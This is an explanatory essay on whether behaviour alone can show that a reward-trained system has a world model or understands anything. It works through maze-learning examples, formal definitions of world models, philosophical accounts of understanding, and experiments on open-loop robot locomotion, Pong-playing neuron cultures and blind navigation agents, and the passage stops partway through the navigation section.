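# Whether behaviour alone can establish that a reward-trained system understands or has a world model

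## What is reward training, and what does behaviour include?

Reward training changes what a system does by following some of its actions with something good or bad. Psychologists study it in animals as instrumental conditioning, and computer scientists call the machine version reinforcement learning. The learner may be a rat, a culture of neurons wired to electrodes, or a program that collects points. In each case the trainer supplies a score but no instructions. In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) use this feature to distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised learning. A reinforcement learner has to find out which actions are rewarded by trying them, whereas a supervised learner is given the correct answer for every example.

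Systems trained this way often come to act as if they know how their surroundings work, and whether they do know is an old dispute. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, trace it to early twentieth-century psychologists who watched rats run mazes for food. The psychologists agreed that the rats made fewer errors and took less time with practice, but disagreed about why. One camp held that training had strengthened connections between stimuli and responses. The psychologist Edward Tolman held that the rats had formed a map of the maze and used it to find their way. The improvement was consistent with both accounts, so it could not show which was right.

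### A learner in a T-shaped maze

A minimal example of reward training is a T-shaped maze with food in the left arm and nothing in the right. After each run, the experimenter returns the learner to the start, at the base of the T.

The *state* is the situation of the learner and its surroundings at one moment. Here the learner can be at the foot, at the junction, in the left arm or in the right arm. The *actions* at the junction are turning left and turning right. The *reward* is a number for how good the result was, here 1 for food and 0 for an empty arm. The *policy* is the rule for which action the learner takes in each situation, given its history or goal where those matter. "At the junction, turn left" is a good policy for this maze. Sutton and Barto point out that a policy can be a simple lookup table or an extensive search, and that the policy alone is enough to determine behaviour.

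The *transition function* also belongs to the maze, not the learner. It gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action taken. In a well-built T-maze, a left turn at the junction leads to the left arm with probability 1. On a slippery floor, that probability might be 0.9, with a 0.1 chance of sliding into the right arm. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) represents the environment with a transition function and lists the learner's own model of the environment as an optional part of the system. A learner can do without such a model because the simplest learning rule requires so little.

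### The simplest learning rule

Suppose the learner keeps one number for each turn, its running estimate of what that turn pays. Both numbers start at 0. After every run the learner revises the number for the turn it took:

new value = old value + rate × (reward − old value)

The part in brackets is the error, the gap between what the learner got and what it had estimated. The rate fixes how much of that gap one run closes. With a rate of 0.5 and a reward of 1, three left turns in a row give:

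- run 1: 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5
- run 2: 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75
- run 3: 0.75 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.875

Each rewarded run halves the distance between the value and 1, so after n rewarded runs the value is 1 − 0.5ⁿ. After three, it is 0.875, and one run without food would then lower it to 0.4375. Sutton and Barto show that a rule of this form computes a weighted average of past rewards in which older ones count for less. At a rate of 0.5, each reward has half the weight of the next one.

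The learner takes the turn with the higher number and picks at random when they tie. This can fail because the rule revises the number only for a turn the learner has taken. If the right arm held food worth 2, a learner that found the left arm first would never discover it. Sutton and Barto simulated 2,000 problems with ten possible actions each, and a learner that always took the best-looking action found the truly best one in only about a third of them. The usual remedy is to occasionally choose at random.

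The rule also discards information. On the slippery floor, the value of turning left would fluctuate around an average of 0.9. It would also settle at 0.9 if a left turn always led to food worth 0.9. The stored number combines where the turn leads with how good it is to be there, and nobody can separate the two by looking at it. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits*, a paper on how people and animals mix learning strategies, makes the general point that learning of this kind discards information about the specific outcomes of actions.

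### Two learners with the same score

A second learner in the same maze, the map learner, records where each turn leads, what it found there and what that was worth. At the junction, it looks up the result of each turn and takes the better one. Choosing an action by predicting its consequences and valuing them is called *model-based control*. The learner that stores one number per turn, the value learner, does *model-free learning*. It learns which actions bring reward but has no built-in component for predicting what those actions lead to.

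Their training records are identical, run for run, if both treat an unvisited arm as worth 0 and break ties with the same coin tosses. Each wanders until it finds the food, then turns left every time and earns a reward of 1 per run.

The experimenter then lets each learner eat the same food away from the maze and makes the learner sick afterwards, so that the food is now worth −1. Psychologists call this outcome devaluation. The map learner follows its record from left turn to left arm to food, finds a value of −1, and goes right. Nothing that happened outside the maze changed the value learner's numbers, which are still 0.875 for left and 0 for right, so it goes left.

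| | Value learner | Map learner |
|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Left 0.875, right 0 | Left turn leads to food worth 1, right turn leads to nothing |
| Choice at the end of training | Left | Left |
| Reward per run at the end of training | 1 | 1 |
| First run after the food turns bad | Left | Right |
| Next run | Right | Right |

In the last row, one bad meal in the maze lowers the value learner's estimate for the left arm from 0.875 to −0.0625. Because this is below 0, it too avoids the left arm from then on, so the two learners behaved differently for only one run. A slower value learner, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of 1, would need seven bad meals before it avoided the arm. In either case, an experimenter who compared only averages over many later runs might see very little difference.

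Sutton and Barto describe a maze in which a rat makes two turns to reach one of four boxes, with rewards of 0, 4, 2 and 3. A rat with well-trained stored values and a rat that plans with a correct model both go left and then right, to the box with a reward of 4. If the experimenter puts the planning rat directly into that box and the reward is now only 1, the rat can immediately work out that turning right twice now gives the largest reward, 3, even though it has never made that switch in practice. The rat with stored values has to run the maze again, possibly many times, before the lower reward changes the stored value of its first turn.

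Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018), in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze*, trained rats in a T-maze with chocolate-flavoured pellets in one arm. The 24 rats that learned the task chose correctly on about 89% of runs in their last training session. A rat could reach that score by always making the same turn or by always heading for the same spot in the room. The experimenters therefore released each rat from the opposite side of the junction, where the two rules lead to opposite arms. Fourteen rats went to the old spot and ten made the old turn, a split that chance could explain. After an hour of free access to the pellets, meant to dull the rats' appetite for them, six went to the old spot and eighteen made the old turn.

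Kosaki and his co-authors conclude that going to a place depends on the food's current value, while making a turn does not. They also consider the possibility that the sated rats knew where the pellets had been and were avoiding that spot. They think this is unlikely, because the same rats were not as strongly drawn to the spot when they still wanted the pellets. But this alternative shows that a single turn in a maze needs a lot of interpretation, even in a test designed to be informative.

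### What "model-free" leaves open

The term "model-free" describes how someone built and trained a system. The value learner has no model, because anyone can list its entire contents, which are two numbers, but a larger model-free system may still have one. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes model-free methods as learning from interaction without *requiring* an explicit predictive model, and a system may come to contain things that its method did not require. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, likewise remark that reinforcement learning researchers usually treat the choice between model-free and model-based as one of method.

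A large neural network has many adjustable numbers, and its designers do not decide in advance what those numbers will represent. Training keeps whatever raises the reward, so if an internal record of the surroundings helps, training may well produce one. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) cite 2023 work by Wijmans and colleagues that reported map-like internal representations in navigation programs with model-free training. Li and colleagues class such maps as representations of how things are, which is less than a prediction of what an action would change. Still, the label "model-free" alone would not have led anyone to expect a map. The label "world model" can also mislead, since a network given that name by its makers need not contain one as Li and colleagues define it.

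The term "model-free" is less definite when applied to animals, because nobody designed them. Calling a rat's choice model-free is a hypothesis about how the rat made it. Dolan and Dayan associate model-free control with habit and model-based control with goal-directed action, and they treat the two as ends of a spectrum of methods.

### Observed and total behaviour

If neither the training score nor the name of the method shows what a system contains, researchers can look at more of its behaviour. How much they can learn this way depends on what "behaviour" includes.

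*Observed behaviour* is the finite record of what a system did in the situations it was in. *Total behaviour* is everything it would do in every possible situation, and nobody sees most of that. Even for the T-maze, no experiment could record all of it. A run can end in four ways (left or right, with or without food), so twenty runs can unfold in 4²⁰ ways, or about 1.1 trillion, and the experimenter sees only one of them.

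The value learner and the map learner have the same observed behaviour in training, but their total behaviour differs because it includes what each would do after the food turns bad. The training record therefore cannot establish that a learner has a map, because a learner without one would leave the same record. A well-chosen test adds to the record and can rule out the plain value learner, but not every other learner without a map. For example, a value learner with one added fixed rule, "after sickness, take the other turn", would pass the test. Catching it would require a further test, perhaps one where the sickness came from some other food. Li and colleagues make the related observation that the crucial question in arguments over neural networks is often whether good performance would carry over to inputs unlike those in the test.

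Total behaviour raises a different problem, because two systems can share it and still choose their actions in different ways. A program could look up each turn in a list that gives the map learner's turn for every possible history of runs and meals. It would have the same total behaviour as the map learner, including on the first run after the food turns bad, but it would predict nothing when it chooses. No test from outside could tell the two apart, because they would act the same way in every situation. Li and colleagues use a similar case, a program that predicts every next position in tic-tac-toe from a stored list of move sequences. They find it unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game, so they look for world models inside a network instead of inferring them from perfect accuracy.

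"Behaviour alone is not enough" can therefore mean two things. It can mean that the behaviour observed is too little evidence, a problem that better tests can partly fix. If it refers to total behaviour, the claim is that having a model or understanding depends partly on how a system produces its actions, so no number of further tests would help. Someone can hold the first, weaker claim without accepting the second.

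This raises three questions. What can reward produce, particularly in a system with poor senses or no built-in model? What must a system contain or be able to do to count as having a world model or understanding anything? And what evidence, from more behaviour or from inside the system, can we use to distinguish systems that meet that standard from those that don't?

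## What counts as a world model, and what counts as understanding?

Researchers apply the term "world model" to very different things. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lists video generators, learned simulators and models of a system's dynamics, and adds that one can even view a policy as implicitly containing a model. The claim that a rat or a program has a world model can therefore be very weak or very strong, depending on the standard used.

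### From correlation to prediction

The weakest standard is correlation, which means that some internal state of the system varies with some state of the world. Suppose an experimenter trains many copies of the value learner from the T-maze, half with food on the left and half with food on the right. After three rewarded runs, each copy stores either 0.875 for left and 0 for right, or the reverse. Anyone who reads the two numbers can say where the food is, so the value learner meets this standard, as does a thermometer. Experimenters can easily get this evidence by recording the internal state and the state of the world together many times, then checking that one predicts the other in new cases.

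A more demanding standard is that the system's contents determine the transition function, which specifies what each action leads to in each state. Unless someone specifies a narrower sense, "world model" means information in the system from which one can predict the effects of actions on its surroundings. As the slippery floor example showed, the value learner does not have this information.

A system that only observes can also lack a world model. Zhu distinguishes passive prediction, which picks up regularities in a stream of observations, from prediction that takes the action into account. A network trained on a thousand films of rats turning left in a maze can predict that the left arm follows the junction, but it has no basis for predicting what would happen after a right turn. To show that a system can make the second kind of prediction, a researcher has to recover the right prediction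 for every state and action, including actions the system rarely takes.

This standard doesn't specify who extracts the information or how. The stored list gives the map learner's turn for every possible history. Its entries switch from left to right when the food on the left goes bad, so someone who compared enough entries could work out that a left turn leads to that food. The list therefore contains this information, even though the program that looks up the entries never extracts it.

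### A formal definition, step by step

Li and colleagues try to exclude information that only an ingenious observer could extract. Their definition has five steps and covers only the present state of the world.

1. The world, W, produces an input, X, through an observation function α, such as a camera or a rat's eyes.
2. The network turns X into an output, Y. Cut the network in the middle and call the activity there Z. The first half, f₁, computes Z from X, and the second half, f₂, computes Y from Z.
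3. Choose a simplified picture of the world, M, and a function φ that gives the correct M for each state of the world.
4. Look for a function g that reads M off the middle activity Z.
5. The network contains the world model M if both routes from the world to M agree, so that φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w.

Both φ and g have to be simple. Otherwise g could perform the whole computation itself, and finding it would reveal little about the network. A simple g is usually a weighted sum of activities. When nobody can describe the world mathematically, Li and colleagues accept any φ that a person can readily understand, though they admit that this standard is vague. They also accept approximate agreement, since few networks do anything perfectly.

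In the value learner, X is the record of past runs, Z is the two stored numbers and Y is the turn. M is +1 if the food is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. After three rewarded runs, (left value − right value) ÷ 0.875 equals M, so the value learner satisfies the basic definition for one fact about the maze, which side the food is on.

Li and colleagues add two conditions to exclude trivial cases, and the value learner fails both. A model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could compute it directly from the input. Here one can, by subtracting the number of rewarded right turns from the number of rewarded left turns and dividing by three. A model is *emergent* only if no equally simple function could compute it from the output. The value learner's output is its turn, and a left turn means food on the left, so the model can be computed from the output just as simply.

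A different learner could pass. Suppose it enters a plus-shaped maze from the south or the north, turns left or right, and then digs for food only if it is hungry and in the west arm. Its inputs are its starting side (+1 for south, −1 for north), its turn (+1 for left, −1 for right) and its hunger. Let M consist of its hunger and the arm it is in (+1 for west, −1 for east). A left turn leads west from the south but east from the north, so the arm's value is the product of the values for side and turn.

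No weighted sum of the inputs gives that product. At a fixed level of hunger, any weighted sum has the same total over the two cases that lead west as over the two that lead east, but the correct totals are +2 for west and −2 for east. If a weighted sum of the activity in the middle of the network gives the arm, then the first half of the network must have computed it, and the model is learned. It is also emergent, because a learner that is not digging could be in the east arm or could have eaten.

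This network tracks where the learner is, but that doesn't require predicting where a turn would take it. To add the missing condition, let T be the model's own rule for updating M after an action a. The model's changes match the world's if φ(state after a) = T(φ(w), a). That is, modelling the state after an action must give the same result as modelling the state before it and then predicting the action's effect. The map learner's record meets this condition, since it takes "junction, left" to "left arm" and "junction, right" to "right arm", just as the maze does.

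### Encoded and used

A system can contain a world model that has no effect on its behaviour. Suppose the value learner had an attached recorder that stored where each turn leads but had no connection to its choices. An investigator would find a perfect map in the combined system, yet the learner would still turn left after the food went bad. The map is *encoded*, because someone can recover it, but not *used*, because no choice depends on it.

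Showing that a system uses a model requires an intervention. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The activity of one neuron matched the reviewer's mood. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. The network therefore used the neuron to set the tone, although tone alone does not determine the next character.

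Li and colleagues call a model *causally complete* if it fully determines the output, as arm and hunger do for the digging learner. They do not expect to find complete models in large language systems. A network may also mix a model with cruder rules, so it can use the model to a greater or lesser degree. They cite studies of a network trained on the board game Othello, which had an internal record of the board but still relied on brittle shortcuts.

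Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul include both requirements in their definition of a world model, quoted in *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026). On their definition, a world model has to preserve the structure of things and processes in the world, and it has to affect behaviour. Piccinini and Hetherington similarly argue that knowing a fact is largely a matter of knowing how to represent it, ground the representation in the fact and use the representation to guide action when needed. On that view, the idle recorder gives the learner no knowledge of the maze, though the value learner might still know something narrower, that turning left has led to reward.

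### When is an internal state a representation?

Radical enactivists would object to calling any of these states representations. They want cognitive science to do without the idea, and they often cite the control of movement as a clear case where nothing needs representing. *From Fly Detectors to Action Control* (2022) replies that scientists already study motor control with reinforcement learning algorithms, and that this work allows a representational interpretation. The reply shows that this interpretation is possible, but showing that we need it would require a criterion for when a state represents anything.

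The fly detectors in the title are cells in a frog's eye that respond to small, dark, moving objects. They would also respond to a moving pellet, and two of the accounts of what an internal state is about that Freeborn (2026) describes in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* seem to conflict over whether that would be a mistake. It would not be one if a state is about whatever it reliably carries information on, because the cells would then be about small, dark, moving things. The other account says a state is about what selection or training gave it the function of tracking, which makes the cells about flies and the response to the pellet a mistake. Reward training supplies this kind of function. The value learner was trained to give left a high number because food was there, so the number is wrong if the food moves.

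A stricter test, also from the philosophical literature, requires the state to resemble its target in structure, guide action, work when the target is absent and let the system detect errors. The map learner's record passes because it has the layout of the maze, it determines the turn, the learner consults it before the arm is in sight, and finding an arm empty can reveal a mistake. The value learner's two numbers guide action and change after errors, but they have no layout that could resemble the maze's. So whether the value learner represents its surroundings depends on which test one accepts.

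### Causal models

The most demanding standard for a world model is that it gives correct answers about interventions, including ones the system has never encountered. Suppose the food is in the left arm of a maze on half of all days, and the experimenter lights a lamp on exactly those days. A learner that sees the lamp lit can be certain the food is on the left. But if a visitor who doesn't know where the food is switches the lamp on, the probability that the food is on the left is only 0.5, because the lamp does not move the food.

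Freeborn writes this difference in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The probability of p when someone observes that X has the value x is P(p | X = x), and the probability of p when someone sets X to x is P(p | do(X = x)). In the lamp example, the first is 1 and the second is 0.5. A learner that had only the correlation would go left in both cases.

A learner that acts has some causal information, because its actions are interventions. But its transition function covers only the actions available to it. A rat in a maze, for example, can choose which way to turn but cannot switch a lamp on or off. To test for a causal model, an experimenter has to break old correlations in ways that are new to the system and check that it responds to the causes rather than to the signs that used to accompany them.

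### Understanding as reliable performance

Causal models are closely related to one account of understanding. According to the philosopher James Woodward, as Chen and colleagues present him, understanding how things connect means being able to answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" This account treats understanding as an ability, while others define it by what the system has inside.

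Chen and colleagues compare the two approaches using two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements and gets 83% of the test questions right. EQUATION computes ½ × g × t², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and gets 76% right because it ignores air resistance. Someone who thinks the score constitutes understanding would favour LOOK-UP, while someone who thinks the score is only evidence for something internal could favour EQUATION, since it contains the relation between time and distance.

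An ability account can also favour EQUATION if the ability includes handling new cases. For a fall of 3.5 seconds, EQUATION gives about 60 metres, while LOOK-UP has no answer unless someone measured that time. This is why "reliable performance under change" is a better behavioural standard than a high score. The experimenter must still decide which changes matter, since success with heavy balls in a vacuum is weak evidence of success with feathers in air.

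The two approaches lead to opposite conclusions about a table with an entry for every possible question. If understanding is purely an ability, such a table would understand falling objects, and John Searle's Chinese room argument is directed against conclusions of this kind. Defining understanding by internal structure alone has a different problem. Chen and colleagues point out that we would hesitate to say that a person understood Newton's law of gravitation if they kept misapplying it, even if a scan showed that their brain encoded it.

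### Freeborn's account

For Freeborn, understanding requires both internal structure and performance. He holds that a system understands a property of a target if it contains an adequate internal model of the target; the model tracks the property without memorising it; stable links, which he calls bridge principles, connect parts of the model to parts of the target; and the system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

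He explains memorising in terms of compression. A hypothesis captures a real pattern if stating it, along with what it leaves unexplained, takes less space than listing the data. Suppose a rat makes 1,000 left turns on a slippery floor and slides into the wrong arm one time in ten. Listing where it ended up takes 1,000 bits, one for each run. Someone who knows the one-in-ten rule can use short codes for the common result and shorten the record to about 469 bits, plus the little it takes to state the rule. If the rat never slipped, the rule alone would be enough to reproduce the record.

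Compression is not sufficient, because a system can compress the wrong pattern. A program that recognises cows by the grass behind them has found a regularity that has little to do with cows. Freeborn therefore adds a robustness test, in which an experimenter changes features that are irrelevant to the property, such as the colour of the maze walls, and checks whether the prediction still holds.

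The last two criteria exclude models that only an outsider can read. The links have to operate automatically whenever the system runs. A probe that an investigator trains afterwards can provide evidence that information is present, but it does not let the system use that information. The recorder attached to the value learner would fail for this reason.

Freeborn also treats understanding as a matter of degree. The astronomer Tycho Brahe could predict where Mars would be by filling gaps between his observations. Kepler could derive the positions from an ellipse, and Newton could derive the ellipse from a law of force. All three had some understanding of the orbits, each more than the one before.

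This account requires little for understanding, as Freeborn intends. The value learner condenses any number of runs into two numbers and uses them to predict which turn is rewarded, so it arguably has a slight understanding of that one property, but none of where the turns lead. Some people will think this is too little to call understanding. Still, under this account, anyone who says that a system understands must say *what* it understands. Freeborn thinks deep learning systems often understand in fragments, each reliable within its own region, with few principles joining them. If that is right, neither one surprising failure nor one impressive success shows how much a system understands overall.

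### Is a world model enough for understanding?

Others think that understanding requires a grasp of reasons that no world model provides. Gupta and Pruthi (2026) defend this view with three cases in *Beyond World Models*. They use "world model" to mean an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They claim that having such a representation does not amount to human-level understanding, though they do not deny that AI systems could understand things.

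The first case comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after falling. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in an input row and tips the first. A particular stretch of dominoes falls if the machine finds a divisor, but with 641 that stretch never falls. A model that tracks every domino provides only the explanation that the neighbouring dominoes did not fall either, whereas the better explanation is that 641 is prime.

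This case counts against models that track only individual dominoes, but a model can have coarser states. Under Li and colleagues' definition, M could be a single number that is 1 if the input is prime and 0 if not. Gupta and Pruthi anticipate this reply and answer that if states can contain any abstraction, no failure could be evidence against the world-model view, and its defenders would be putting the understanding into the states.

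That answer is fair against someone who adds a new state after each failure. It is less convincing against a researcher who names the state in advance, looks for it inside the system and checks whether changing it changes the system's predictions, because that hypothesis could turn out false. So the domino case shows that a model at the wrong level of description is not enough, a weaker conclusion than the one they want.

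Their second case is mathematical proof. Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. Gupta and Pruthi use Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that any prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For 13, the proof collects all triples of positive whole numbers with x² + 4yz = 13, which are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). One way of pairing the triples leaves one unpaired, so the number of triples is odd. Pairing them by swapping y and z must therefore leave one unpaired too. That triple has y equal to z, here (3, 1, 1), so 13 = 3² + 2².

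Many mathematicians can check this argument easily and still feel they do not understand it. Gupta and Pruthi say that a model of the steps would not be enough to identify the key idea, explain why anyone would choose those triples, or outline the strategy.

I think they are partly right, but one sentence should not settle it.

A model that can answer what-if questions recovers some of what they say is missing. For example, applying the same construction to 7, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, gives no triples to pair, and this shows where the proof needs its assumption. Explaining why the triples were a natural choice is harder, because that depends on what the mathematician was trying to achieve and what else they could have tried, and a record of valid steps contains neither. This is the most successful of the three cases, but it concerns understanding arguments, which few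 people would expect of a rat in a maze.

The third case is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain sharp frequencies. Karl Popper held that someone who can picture the orbits but does not know about this problem does not understand the theory as a solution to it. That seems correct about the theory, but the person could still understand atoms. Similarly, a system could predict how an atom behaves under every intervention without any knowledge of the physics of 1913. Chen and colleagues recommend specifying the target in any claim about understanding, and here understanding the theory is easy to confuse with understanding atoms.

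Together, the cases show that some kinds of understanding involve purposes and explanations as well as predictions, but not that understanding one's surroundings always does.

### Understanding, cognition and consciousness

None of these standards includes experience. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness, and Chen and colleagues treat consciousness as an optional condition for either an ability account or a structural one. They support the condition with the example of a person who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, but who may understand this better after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. Perhaps consciously picturing something adds a kind of understanding that a system without experience could not have. But people often feel that they understand things when they do not, which counts against the condition.

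Cognition is broader than understanding. If it means taking in information, storing it and using it to control behaviour, then the value learner has a little cognition even though it has no model of where its turns lead. Radical enactivists go further and accept cognition without any representation. Saying that a rat *believes* the food is on the left is a separate claim, and the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson have proposed behavioural criteria for it.

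A system can have a world model without being conscious, or be conscious without having a world model. A program might plan with a perfect model and feel nothing, and a rat might feel hungry while acting purely from habit. So evidence that a system has a world model is not evidence that it is conscious, and doubts about its consciousness are no reason to deny that it has a world model.

### The standards and their evidence

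| Standard | What the system needs | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | An internal state that varies with a state of the world | Paired records of both, checked on new cases |
| Transition information | Contents that fix the result of each action in each state | Correct predictions recovered for all actions, including rare ones |
| Matching structure in use | A model whose states and changes match the world's, and on which choices depend | A simple readout of the model, checks that input and output do not already supply it, and interventions that alter behaviour as predicted |
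| Causal model | Correct answers about changes to any part of what it models | Responses to unfamiliar interventions that break old correlations |
| Reliable performance under change | Success across a stated range of new conditions | Varied behavioural tests across that range |
| Freeborn's systematic understanding | A compact model, stable links to the target and the ability to derive predictions from the model | Robustness tests, together with evidence that the system itself uses such a model |
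| Grasp of reasons | The ability to explain why something holds and which parts matter | Answers to why and what-if questions, which are hard to put to a system without language |
| Conscious understanding | Relevant subjective experience | No widely accepted measure exists |

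## What can reward training achieve with little or no sensing?

A learner can earn a lot of reward with very little information about its surroundings, as long as the same actions keep working, as they do when walking on a flat floor. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023), Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues made simulated robots walk, hop and swim using a program that receives no information about the robot or the ground. Engineers call this open-loop control because the results of a command never feed back into the program that issued it.

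### Walking without sensors

The program consists of oscillators, one for each joint. Each oscillator gives the angle its joint should have at a given time:

desired angle = a × sin(θ + φ) + b

The phase θ increases with time, a sets how far the joint swings, b sets the middle of the swing, and φ sets where in the cycle the joint starts. With a = 30° and b = 10°, a joint swings between −20° and 40°. If the matching joint on the other leg starts half a cycle later, one leg is forward when the other is back, as in walking. The phase increases at one speed while the leg swings and at another while the foot is on the ground. At two cycles per second for the swing and one for the time on the ground, the two halves of the cycle take 0.25 and 0.5 seconds. Since nothing in the formula depends on what happens to the robot, a computer could work out every angle before the robot moves.

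A search algorithm uses reward to set the oscillators' adjustable numbers. It tries many settings, receives the total reward for each run and moves towards the settings that scored well. Raffin and colleagues compared the tuned oscillators with neural networks trained by two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, for a million steps each. The oscillators had about a dozen adjustable numbers, on average 800 times fewer than the PPO networks and 27,000 times fewer than the SAC networks.

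| Simulated body | Oscillators | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" | 1,235 | 796 | 4,514 |
| "Half-cheetah" | 2,400 | 1,770 | 10,538 |
| One-legged hopper | 1,241 | 1,817 | 4,039 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 334 | 240 |
| Two-legged walker | 1,508 | 1,817 | 3,192 |

The oscillators are about as good as PPO overall, but SAC is far better on every body except the swimmer. (The published PPO results for the hopper and the walker are identical, including the margin of error, so one of them may be a misprint.)

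The ranking changed when Raffin and colleagues added noise to one sensor. SAC's scores fell quickly as the noise increased, while the oscillators' scores stayed the same because they did not use the sensor. A SAC network trained with the noise learned to ignore that sensor, so the networks trained without it had depended on a reading they did not need. Random pushes lowered the oscillators' scores, however, and a robot that walks this way cannot recover from a fall.

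On a real four-legged robot the size of a cat, SAC's speed dropped from 0.81 metres per second in simulation to 0.04, while the oscillators' speed dropped from 0.55 to 0.36. This result is weaker evidence about sensing, because SAC's main problem was jerky commands, and the experimenters had deliberately left out the usual methods of preparing a network for real hardware.

The robots did have some sensing. The part trained by reward had none, but it relied on a separate controller that read each joint's actual angle and speed. The controller used these readings to convert each desired angle into a force on the joint. Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the environment.

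During a run, the oscillators' internal state varies only with the clock, so they do not meet even the correlation standard for a world model. An observer could not tell this from their scores alone. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) cites the experiment as a case where systems with similar scores behave differently, and an experimenter can expose the difference by disturbing the system.

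### Neurons that play Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*) trained a system that did have to respond to a signal. They grew roughly a million brain cells, from mouse embryos or human stem cells, on a chip whose electrodes could stimulate the cells and record their activity. They named the system DishBrain and connected it to a simple version of the video game Pong.

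Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells. The choice of electrode gave the ball's height, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 per second, gave its distance. Activity in one region of the chip moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same short burst. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball then restarted in a random direction.

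A culture of neurons has no obvious use for points or food, so the experimenters based the reward on a theory called the free energy principle. According to this theory, self-organising systems act in ways that keep their input predictable. If that is right, predictable stimulation should work as a reward and unpredictable stimulation as a punishment.

Over 399 sessions, the experimenters compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen. Rallies became longer with both mouse and human cells, but not with chips that had no cells, cultures that moved the paddle without receiving the ball's position, or a simulated paddle driven by random noise.

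The effect was statistically clear but small within the game, where the experimenters counted any rally of more than three hits as long. If their tests paired the early and late scores from each session, the published statistics imply an average gain of about 0.6 standard deviations for mouse cells and 0.9 for human cells. These sessions came from only nine mouse cultures and eleven human ones, and repeated sessions with one culture are not independent evidence. The human cultures also began worse than the chips without cells, so part of their gain was recovery from a poor start. But by the later period, both kinds of culture averaged longer rallies than every control group.

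A second experiment tested whether the feedback mattered. After a hit or a miss, some cultures received the usual stimulation and others received none. A third group played a version in which the ball kept bouncing after a miss. All three groups received the ball's position, but only the cultures with the usual stimulation improved significantly over time.

None of this requires a model of the game. A rule that moves the paddle towards the ball's current height would produce long rallies. Kagan and colleagues suggest that predictable bursts may stabilise connections between neurons while unpredictable ones disrupt them. A culture that kept the firing patterns that came before hits and lost those that came before misses would improve without predicting anything. They also point out that in one video the paddle often moves towards where the ball will return before the ball has reached the back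 wall. A habit formed on common paths of the ball could produce this movement, even though it looks like prediction. The cultures also seemed to have to learn afresh in each new session.

The paper's title also claims that the neurons exhibit sentience, which the paper defines as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. The value learner from the T-maze arguably qualifies, since it responds to food by changing its two numbers. Most people use "sentience" to mean the capacity to feel something, which the experiment doesn't test.

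In the letter *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, thirty scientists (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) objected to the claims and described a widespread negative reaction among researchers. In their reply, *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) say they meant "sentience" in a technical and deflationary sense. They compare it with "surprise", which in their theory measures how improbable an input is. They accept that they left out some relevant earlier work, but reject the charge of overselling. Their explanation makes the claim easier to defend only because it makes the claim much weaker than most readers of the original paper's title would have assumed.

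A later paper, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, compares how much practice DishBrain cultures and reward-trained networks need. Even if the cultures clearly needed less, that would not show that they have a model. With a learning rate of 1, the value learner reaches its final value after one rewarded run, but it has no record of where the turn leads.

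### Finding a way through unseen buildings

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) studies reward-trained networks on a task that seems to require a map. In each run, the network starts somewhere in a simulated copy of a real building and must reach a target such as "5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start". It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop. It senses only its own motion, which gives its exact position and heading relative to the start. It has no vision, hearing or touch, so it can detect a wall only by trying to move forward and travelling less than 25 centimetres.

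During training, the network earned reward for shortening its walking distance to the target and for stopping at the target. The experimenters calculated that distance from the real floor plan, so the rewards carried some information about walls that the network could not sense. During testing, it received no reward and had to navigate 18 buildings it had never entered.

The network reached the target in 95.1% of runs. Its path efficiency, which is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, averaged 62.9%, counting failed runs as zero. For comparison, the experimenters wrote a simple rule that heads for the target and follows any wall it meets until the way is clear. They also gave the rule information the network did not have about whether going left or right around each wall was better.

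| System | Runs that reached the target | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind network, new buildings | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Wall-following rule with extra information | 100% | 46.0% |
| Network with a depth camera, new buildings | 94.0% | 83.0% |
| Blind network without memory | Nearly 0% | Nearly 0% |
| Blind network trained in one building, tested there | 100% | 99% |
| The same network, new buildings | 0% | 0% |

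The network needed memory to succeed. Without memory, it could not compare its current position with its previous one, so it could not detect that it had hit a wall. A simple classifier could detect from the full network's memory, with 98% accuracy, whether the last move had caused a collision. The network also used much older information. Its performance kept improving until its memory covered about a thousand steps, in which it travelled 89 metres on average.

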